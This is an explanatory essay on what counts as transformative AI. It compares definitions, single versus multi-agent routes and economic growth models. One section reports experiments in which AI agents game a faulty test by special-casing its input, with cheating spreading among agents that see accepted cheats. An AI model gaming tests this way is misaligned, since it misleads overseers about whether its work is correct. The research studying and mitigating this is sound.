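# Which AI Systems Could Transform Society? The Open Questions about Architectures and Capabilities

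## What "transformative" means and how it differs from "human-level"

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change in society comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large, settled civilizations. The industrial revolution brought factories, mechanized manufacturing and the economic growth that has continued ever since. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" compare a machine with a person, whereas "transformative" describes the effect on the world and leaves open what kind of machine causes it.

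### From the machine to the world

People who argue about AI's impact often confuse architecture, capability, use, and effect on society. Architecture is how a system is built, including the type of model, how it learns, and how its parts connect. A capability is something the system can do when tested. Use is what people do with it, and the effect on society is whatever changes as a result. Suppose a model can find flaws in software. That capability doesn't determine whether defenders will use it to patch programs, attackers will use it to break in, or the developer will keep the model to itself. Even if a few banks use it, little may change for everyone else.

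*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organization RAND, sorts forecasts in a similar way. Some forecasters predict when a capability will first exist, some when products and workplaces will adopt it, and some when it will measurably affect productivity, labor markets or national security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

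Today's leading models mostly share one broad architecture, the transformer. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and it has an "attention" mechanism that picks out which parts of an input matter most. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and have it predict what comes next or what is missing. An algorithm adjusts the connections after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then train the model further by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). The model produces answers, and the training strengthens the kinds that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a check of a mathematical solution. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.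 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and a memory, and running it in a loop in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again.

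What an AI system can do depends on the model and on what the model is connected to, which can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the testers' standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

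### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky's short definition is the comparison with the two revolutions. Because it leaves so much to judgment, he added a longer one, which AI satisfies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to become the main driver of a change on the scale of the two revolutions.
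- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its center that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

The AI must be able to do the work "unaided", but Karnofsky thought that human scientists might well keep working with such systems, and that the two together might make faster progress than the AI alone. The date in the description of paid work also matters, because people move into new jobs as machines take over old ones. If the test used whatever jobs existed at the time, AI might never pass it.

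The short and long definitions do not always cover the same systems, as Karnofsky acknowledged. An AI able to do most of the paid work of 2016 would meet the long definition even if nobody had used it yet and society had not changed. Conversely, an AI that could never run a research program alone might help human chemists find an extremely cheap source of energy that remakes the economy. That change would be large enough for the short definition, and AI arguably would have brought it about. But the AI would fit none of the long definition's three descriptions, because the chemists were indispensable, people still do most jobs, and the new technology is an energy technology.

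Karnofsky thought anything meeting the long definition would "quite likely" meet the short one. That is a prediction about how the systems would be used. It may be right, but people should debate it, and building it into a definition obscures the debate. The short definition is cleaner because it is based only on effects.

The definition also sets a very high bar. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He suspected this was partly because the phrase "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death,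 the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, and the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. By this standard, an AI that changed offices as much as electricity changed factories would not be transformative.

A comparison with the eighteenth century is hard to use in forecasting, so forecasters who want something easier to measure often substitute a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work, as Sarma and colleagues note. Faster growth is an effect of AI, but "automation" can describe only a capability if it means that machines could do the work rather than that they are doing it.

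### The human-level terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but more precise definitions differ. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a research group that tests AI systems, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper on international security, which described systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR itself defines it as AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to the standard of an expert, including complicated projects that take months. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that drafted contracts and diagnosed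 illnesses as well as a middling practitioner could be AGI by the DeepMind definition but fall well short of METR's. Other definitions of AGI use economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output, and these have more in common with "transformative" than with the other definitions of AGI.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined it for its respondents as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. "Every task" includes physical ones, so an AI that did all desk work at an expert level but couldn't wire a new house would be AGI by METR's definition but not HLMI.

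HLMI has also been defined less strictly. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper on a survey held in 2019, defined it as machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition about cost. Machines that did 95% of those tasks that well, but at ten times a worker's wage, would count as HLMI in that survey but not in the one by Grace and colleagues.

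Full automation of labor, the companion term in Grace and colleagues' survey, is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That is very close to HLMI, with occupations in place of tasks, yet respondents put the two roughly 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but one of their guesses is that some respondents took full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers. Sarma and colleagues also describe the term as requiring economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues had instructed respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". By that wording, full automation of labor could arrive while almost everyone still had a job, for example because laws or customers required human doctors and drivers. While that lasted, society might have full automation of labor without transformative AI.

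Superintelligence lies above all of these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, used the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Genewein and colleagues go further and require a system to outperform large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. (Without a limit on technology, the experts could in principle win by building a superintelligence first.) Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which beat a top professional at the board game Go, because it was superhuman in only one domain. An AI that only matched human experts in every domain would not qualify either.

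Karnofsky meant "transformative" to be less restrictive than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence. He imagined an AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Such an AI could be bad at most other things and still be transformative. Conversely, Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI may prove to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The definitions therefore allow transformative AI and AGI to occur separately, but how likely that is depends on facts about AI and society.

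The launch of GPT-6 Astra showed how imprecise the term "AGI" now is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded at the press briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test. There is no generally accepted test. Astra's results were strong but uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. A system with these results may be AGI under one person's definition and not under another's. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether it is transformative, because that depends on how it changes economies,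 laboratories and armies.

### Three sizes of transformation

"Transformative" is also used loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found consultants, think tanks and the White House all describing AI as already "transforming" business or the world. One scholar had defined transformative AI by ability, as anything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels and three tests to tell them apart.

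The first test is practical irreversibility, which means that no group could undo the change even if it had the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity meets this test, because removing it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. So does the effect of nuclear weapons on conflict between great powers. Irreversibility is not enough, though, because the layout of the QWERTY keyboard is also more or less locked in, and nobody would call it a transformation of society. The other tests are breadth, meaning how many important parts of life change, and extremity, meaning how large the change is in measures of human progress and well-being.

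| Level | Practically irreversible | Broad | Extreme | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Yes, mainly in one domain | No | Not required | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Yes | Yes | Not required | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Authors use the term "transformative AI" differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it for AI with an impact about as large as electricity's. Karnofsky uses it for AI with a larger impact, which they call "radically transformative."

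The scheme also has a gap. For practical reasons, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider only cases in which breadth and extremity rise together, which leaves no obvious place for a change that is extreme but confined to one domain. They put surveillance and autonomous weapons at the narrow level, but grant that surveillance might lead to lasting authoritarian rule and autonomous weapons to an unprecedented war between great powers. If so, classifying a change as "narrow" based on where it begins tells us little about its eventual effects.

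All three levels concern *potential* for impact, since nobody can be certain in advance how much change a given type of AI will bring about. Karnofsky's short definition refers to the change itself, so people can apply it with confidence only after the change has happened. Before then, a claim that some AI would be transformative has to rest on a chain of causes from a capability, through its use, to an effect on the whole of society.

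Neither scheme requires the effect to be good. Karnofsky's list includes surveillance and weapons. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate the industrial revolution with two steeply rising curves, one for economic output and one for the capacity to make war. They think radically transformative AI could either erase or strengthen the inequalities left by colonialism. AI researchers are also uncertain about where superhuman AI would lead. Of those Grace and colleagues surveyed, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

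## The case that no single kind of system is required

Nobody has shown that transformative AI must have a particular design or set of abilities, and there are three reasons not to assume that it must. Several capabilities could each transform society. More than one architecture could supply a given capability. And the same capability can have large or small effects, depending on what it costs, who uses it and how well other people can defend themselves. If all of this is right, nobody could work out which system would cause a transformation just from knowing that one was coming, or predict whether a system would transform society from even a complete description of it.

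### The argument step by step

The claim about capabilities usually rests on Karnofsky's long definition, which includes AI scientists, AI workers, and AI-driven surveillance or weapons. A system could be excellent at one of these jobs and useless at the others. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many ways of getting there, some of which didn't require copying most of what a human brain does. Some of the paths he imagined may not work, though.

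Systems with different architectures have mastered chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules written largely by hand. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero played even better, using a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. It is less certain that different architectures could run a laboratory or a company, because nearly all the systems that come close to such work today are transformers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that AI able to do most economically relevant tasks could be a single human-level intelligence or a large number of separate services that together cover those tasks.

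Falling costs alone can change how a capability affects society. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If the trends hold for a decade, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The capability would stay the same, but access to it would spread from governments and very large companies to almost anyone. Genewein and colleagues expect some such "cognitive industrialization" even if the best models stop improving. They also warn that rivals may have to keep paying for the newest models, because cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders in computer security to use far more of it. If both sides gained equally, the balance between them might hardly change.

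Mass surveillance is already feasible for a state with enough money, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think politics matters more than technology in determining whether it permanently strengthens authoritarian governments.

### What history supports

A technology can have a deep effect on society without having many uses. Nuclear weapons changed war and great-power politics but left most of daily life unchanged, whereas electricity changed nearly everything. Nuclear weapons also didn't lead, at least directly, to a broader technology that changed the rest of life.

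The industrial revolution is harder to trace to any one technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus among historians that a single technology has ever caused change on that scale. They attribute such changes to clusters of technologies, perhaps combined with other social conditions.

The economic historian Crafts (2003) concluded in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam power, the obvious candidate for a single cause of British productivity growth, never contributed enough to dominate it. Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker into a part due to more equipment and a part due to greater efficiency. Steam added an estimated 0.02 percentage points a year at most between 1760 and 1830. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. Steam's estimated contribution peaked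 at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870.

The delay had a lot to do with cost. A horsepower did the same work in 1870 as in 1830, but its yearly cost in a Lancashire textile mill had fallen from about £20 to £8. Over those 40 years, Britain's steam power grew from 160,000 horsepower to about 2 million.

Crafts's figures don't show whether the industrial revolution could have happened without steam. They cover the direct contribution of engines and railways but leave out indirect benefits, such as denser industrial towns, which he thought might have been much more important after 1850. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that steam seems to have driven the industrial revolution at first, as the domestication of plants did the agricultural one. So one technology may have been necessary but not sufficient. Crafts's later paper, *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*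 (2021), describes the essence of the industrial revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention". That fits the idea of a cluster, since a new method of invention produces many inventions, but it also gives some support to the view that one capability, the automation of research, matters more than the rest.

It isn't obvious how AI fits this pattern. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe AI as an underlying method that produces many technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. If so, AI could supply a whole cluster by itself.

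### How limited systems could add up

A transformation might also come from many limited AI systems working together, none of which could bring it about alone. Drexler (2019) developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He treated AI as a set of services, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, and asked what could perform each one. Often several specialized systems could do it, with others coordinating them. A chemical company employs different people to do chemistry, keep the accounts and design the pumps, and Drexler saw little reason to build one AI that did all three. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep growing until it covered nearly every task people do, even if no system in it had general intelligence.

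Such a collection needs a way to send each task to the right system. Drexler suggested representing tasks as points in a mathematical space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space. A narrow service covers a small region, while a service that builds new services covers a very large one, though it is slow to start because it has to build something before it can do the task. Drexler also found division of labor inside a single model. In a 2017 translation system, one component passed each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks had the same design but came to specialize in different aspects of language during training.

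Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across the whole range of human knowledge, but today's general-purpose models come much closer to that than the networks of 2019 did. Their success weakens the case that broad ability will come from specialized systems, though it doesn't show that broad ability requires a single agent.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AGI. It describes "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that has general ability even though no single agent does. For example, to produce a financial report, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures, and another writes and runs code to analyze the trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results into a report that none of them could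 have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly because of cost, since a business rarely needs the most capable and expensive model when a cheap, specialized one is good enough. General ability might build up gradually as agents with new skills joined, or it might appear suddenly when somebody introduced a better coordinator. The network could also include people. If the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

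The financial report illustrates how a group can do more than its members, but it doesn't show that the job requires a group. The agents differ mostly in their tools, and one agent with all the tools might be able to do the job.

Large projects provide better evidence. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 copies of its Claude model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler came to 100,000 lines, cost $20,000, and could build the core of the Linux operating system. In a larger effort that began in August 2026, Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Anthropic reports that the agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking one another's statements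 and proving them. Humans wrote no mathematics except the one-line goal. All the agents ran on Anthropic's general-purpose research model, so they divided the labor without being the narrow specialists that Drexler had in mind.

Neither project included a single agent with the same computing budget for comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools, instructions and amount of computation. On financial analysis, the kind of work in Tomašev and colleagues' example, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. A team has to split its budget among its members and use some of it for messages, which is worthwhile only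 if the parts of the job are fairly independent.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already solved more than 45% of the problems. This counts against the patchwork view, because groups would have the advantage on fewer tasks as individual models improved. But the finding is only a tendency, and their statistical model explained a little over a third of the variation in performance. There will also presumably be harder tasks on which single agents still fail.

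Groups can also waste the expertise they have. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On five standard benchmarks, the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. Telling them who the expert was didn't close the gap, because the agents kept looking for a compromise between expert and inexpert answers. Larger teams did worse. The same habit of compromise meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage. Pappu and colleagues gave their teams no roles or plan, whereas the Fermat agents worked from a shared plan. A patchwork's capabilities therefore depend on its organization as well as its members.

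### Groups behave differently from single agents

How agents are organized affects how they behave as well as how much they can do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which an AI earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It reports 17 experiments on six commercial models, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work.

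Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test listed a wrong answer as correct, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the bad test, or submit correct code and fail. Agents could cheat by making the bad test pass, for instance with code that recognized the test's input and returned the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each one.

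Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when working alone. The share was 94% among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Results differed a good deal between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

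Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped mostly when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

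Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second problem. Cheating did persist within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

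Some of this cheating has little to do with groups. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A record of an accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the method is allowed, and a lone agent could presumably learn both from its own files.

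Even so, the model was identical in both settings. A developer who tested Luna only by itself would have measured 7% and badly underestimated how often it would cheat in a team. This supports the claim that nobody can infer a system's effects from its parts alone. The experiments measured misconduct, not ability, so they are not evidence that groups of limited agents could transform society. The choice of model also still matters, since Claude had a clean record.

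### How far the argument goes

There are many plausible routes to transformative AI, and nobody has proved that any one design is necessary. One could still turn out to be, and the routes need not be equally likely. Someone could accept this whole argument and still think there is a 90% chance that the first transformative AI will be a single, broadly capable system.

Routes that look different may also depend on the same thing. The Fermat agents, the compiler agents and Vaid's agents all ran on large language models. If such models stopped improving too early, the single-system route and the patchwork route might fail together. Shared dependence of this kind would weaken Karnofsky's reasoning from many paths. Suppose five routes to transformative AI each have a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 41% if they are independent, but only 10% if all five depend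 on the same breakthrough and succeed or fail together.

The evidence about the routes is uneven too. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up computing power and data, new designs, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They think all four could advance in parallel and help one another. But only scaling has enough past data for forecasters to fit a model to. That makes it the easiest route to study, but not necessarily the most likely to succeed.

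A more practical objection is that such an inclusive concept can't guide action. If transformative AI could be a camera network, a drug-discovery program or ten thousand cooperating chatbots, the concept doesn't help a government choose which to inspect when it has money for only one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept part of this objection. They call inclusiveness both a strength and a limitation of the term, and think using the term ambiguously makes forecasting and communication harder.

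Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone address this with their three levels, which require people to say how large a change they mean. Different levels call for different preparations. Wider use of existing surveillance tools or autonomous weapons could irreversibly change one domain without any technical advance, so governments can't wait for better AI before dealing with it. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution is more speculative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that smaller transformations might not come first, in which case there would be no early warning. Karnofsky wanted an inclusive term for another reason. A narrower term would leave out an AI that excelled in only a few domains, which might still deserve attention even if its risks and benefits differed from those of a superintelligence.

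An inclusive concept can also lead to precautions that someone expecting a single powerful machine would have little reason to take. General ability might first appear in a network, where tests of individual models could miss it, so Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking which tasks groups of agents can do that no member can do alone. Vaid recommends that shared systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

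The three levels sort outcomes by size. To choose between the camera network and the drug-discovery program, the government in the example would also need to know how likely each is to lead to a given outcome, which would require examining the case for each route separately.

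## The view that only broadly capable AI would be enough

On the most demanding view, AI will transform society only when it can replace people in most kinds of work, including manual work. Karnofsky's description of AI that could do most of the paid work of 2016 comes close to this. The argument is that nearly everything people produce takes many steps. A new hospital needs drawings, permits, concrete, wiring and nurses. An AI that drew up the plans in a minute would save months of architects' time, but the hospital still couldn't open until builders had finished it.

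### What a slow step costs

Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *s*, and the faster part now takes *s*/*k*. Therefore:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If an AI works 100 times faster than people and can do 90% of a job, with people doing the rest, the job takes 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, which is about 9 times faster. If the AI can do 99%, the job takes 0.01 + 0.0099 = 0.0199 of the original time, which is about 50 times faster.

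An infinitely fast AI that could do only 90% of a job would make the whole job at most 10 times faster. So once AI is fast, making it faster gains very little, while extending it to most of the remaining tenth multiplies the speedup by more than five. An AI that did a fifth of all work instantly would speed up the whole by just 25%.

The same arithmetic works for an entire economy if *s* is the share of all working time. A ninefold rise in output per hour of work would be enormous, so AI could have a very large effect without doing the last few percent of the work. But the formula does imply that AI that excels in only a small part of the economy can't have an effect of that size, at least not directly.

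### When people can avoid the slow tasks

The formula assumes that nobody can make do with less of the slow tasks, and often people can. If design becomes nearly free while bricklaying stays slow, builders can switch to houses made of factory-built panels. Buyers can also spend less on houses and more on whatever AI has made cheap. Economists measure how easily one thing replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, people need every task in fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier swaps. If workers can also move freely between tasks, the formula becomes:

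overall speed-up = ((1 − s) + s·k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives back the simple formula. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches k^s. With *k* = 100, the results are:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | No substitution (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.6) | Easier substitution (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.9 times | 10 times |
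| 90% | 9 times | 34 times | 63 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 88 times | 95 times |

As long as σ is below 1, the slow tasks still cap output, however fast the AI becomes. If σ is 1 or above, a fast enough AI could in principle raise output without limit while doing only a small share of the work. The case for breadth therefore depends on tasks being hard to swap for one another.

### Why ordinary jobs may matter more than research

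Several heads of AI companies expect AI's greatest benefits to come through scientific research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They grant that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they claim that the same technology would be worth more doing all other jobs.

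Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. According to official statistics, research by private firms contributed roughly 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about the same amount. Together, the two account for about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from factors like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

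These figures probably understate research's contribution. This kind of accounting credits computers to investment, even though firms could give them to workers only because somebody had invented them. Crafts's estimates for steam left out indirect benefits in much the same way. Erdil and Barnett answer that even economists who credit research with all growth in efficiency estimate that output responds about half as strongly to research spending as to labor. But those estimates compare the effects of small changes around today's levels, so they don't settle what would happen if AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold, the possibility that people who stress the automation of AI research have in mind.

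Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is a much broader job than it looks. They took a US government list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning, counting writing, coding and mathematics as abstract reasoning. Only six qualified, including just one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. They reason that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most ordinary jobs. They therefore expect several disruptive waves of job automation, visible to everyone, before science accelerates greatly.

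Erdil and Barnett's judgments about the 14 tasks were guesses, and some tasks on the "no" side, such as planning and directing studies, don't obviously require physical work. Agents have since carried out long projects of the kind they thought would need more than reasoning, including the eleven-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But their argument is much stronger for medicine and materials, where research requires physical experiments, than for mathematics.

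People who hold this view can still expect large effects. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu predicted that AGI would arrive in 2045 or later and doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself, but they still expected an economy that doubles every year or two. Both have a commercial interest in the question because they co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

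### A model of the whole economy

Epoch AI has also tried to calculate how automation would affect growth. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how spending on chips affects the output of the world economy and how that output in turn affects spending on chips.

The model converts investment into "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and then converts effective compute into automation. It ranks tasks from simple to complex, and the user chooses how much compute it takes to automate all of them and how far below that level AI starts to make a noticeable difference. Between the two levels, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same number of tasks. If the levels are five factors of ten apart, for example, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. Compute that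 isn't training new models runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one human worker.

Output then follows from a standard equation:

Y = A · L^(1 − α − μ) · K^α · F^μ

Y is output, L is the combined labor of people and digital workers, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. A is general efficiency, which the model holds constant, and α and μ set how much K and F matter. The model combines tasks into L using an elasticity below 1 (about 0.6 by default, as in the middle column of the table), so the tasks that only people can do hold back the total. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment. Some of the investment buys more compute, and the cycle repeats.

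Growth speeds up in the model because investors can build digital workers, whereas the human population grows slowly regardless of investment. Once AI can do every task, labor can expand as fast as machinery. Until then, the supply of people limits how much gets done on the tasks AI can't do.

The announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. In a later analysis, *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that growth could pass 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it had automated roughly 50% to 70%. They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming together that investors were unsure how far automation could go, developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth still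 reached 12% a year at 40% automation, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

These results count against the view that little happens until AI can do nearly everything. But a surge in growth that begins when AI can do 30% of tasks can't last long if AI stays at 30%. With an elasticity of 0.6, even an unlimited number of digital workers on those tasks would raise combined labor only about 2.4 times, and growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in about five years. For growth to continue after that, AI has to keep taking over more tasks. More than doubling output in five years would still be extraordinary, so in this model broad capability is needed mainly to sustain growth.

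The model can't show whether AI needs robots, because it assumes that software can replace a worker at any task without one and doesn't separate manual from mental work. *GATE* attributes this omission to a lack of good measurements of what physical tasks are worth and how robot labor would scale. Readers therefore can't take the 30% to mean, for example, the share of work done at a desk. If desk work were half of all work, the table suggests that an AI 100 times faster than people at all of it could speed up the economy by 2 to 10 times, depending on substitution.

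Other omissions lower the model's growth estimates. For example, it leaves out any help that AI gives to research outside computing. But its default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves think extremely unlikely, and an optimal level of AI investment for 2025 of $25 trillion. The results should be trusted only as a guide to how the parts of the model interact, which is how Potlogea and Ho present them.

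### What robots can do so far

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind. DeepMind tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A companion model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but that DeepMind had not disclosed the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

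Without those details, it's hard to say how close the robot is to replacing a worker. If 96% is the success rate for one container and failures are independent, the robot would fill 20 containers in a row without a mistake only 44% of the time. Someone would have to stand by to fix the errors. That person might be able to look after many robots, which would still save the factory a lot of labor, but the savings could disappear if one missing bracket stops the line.

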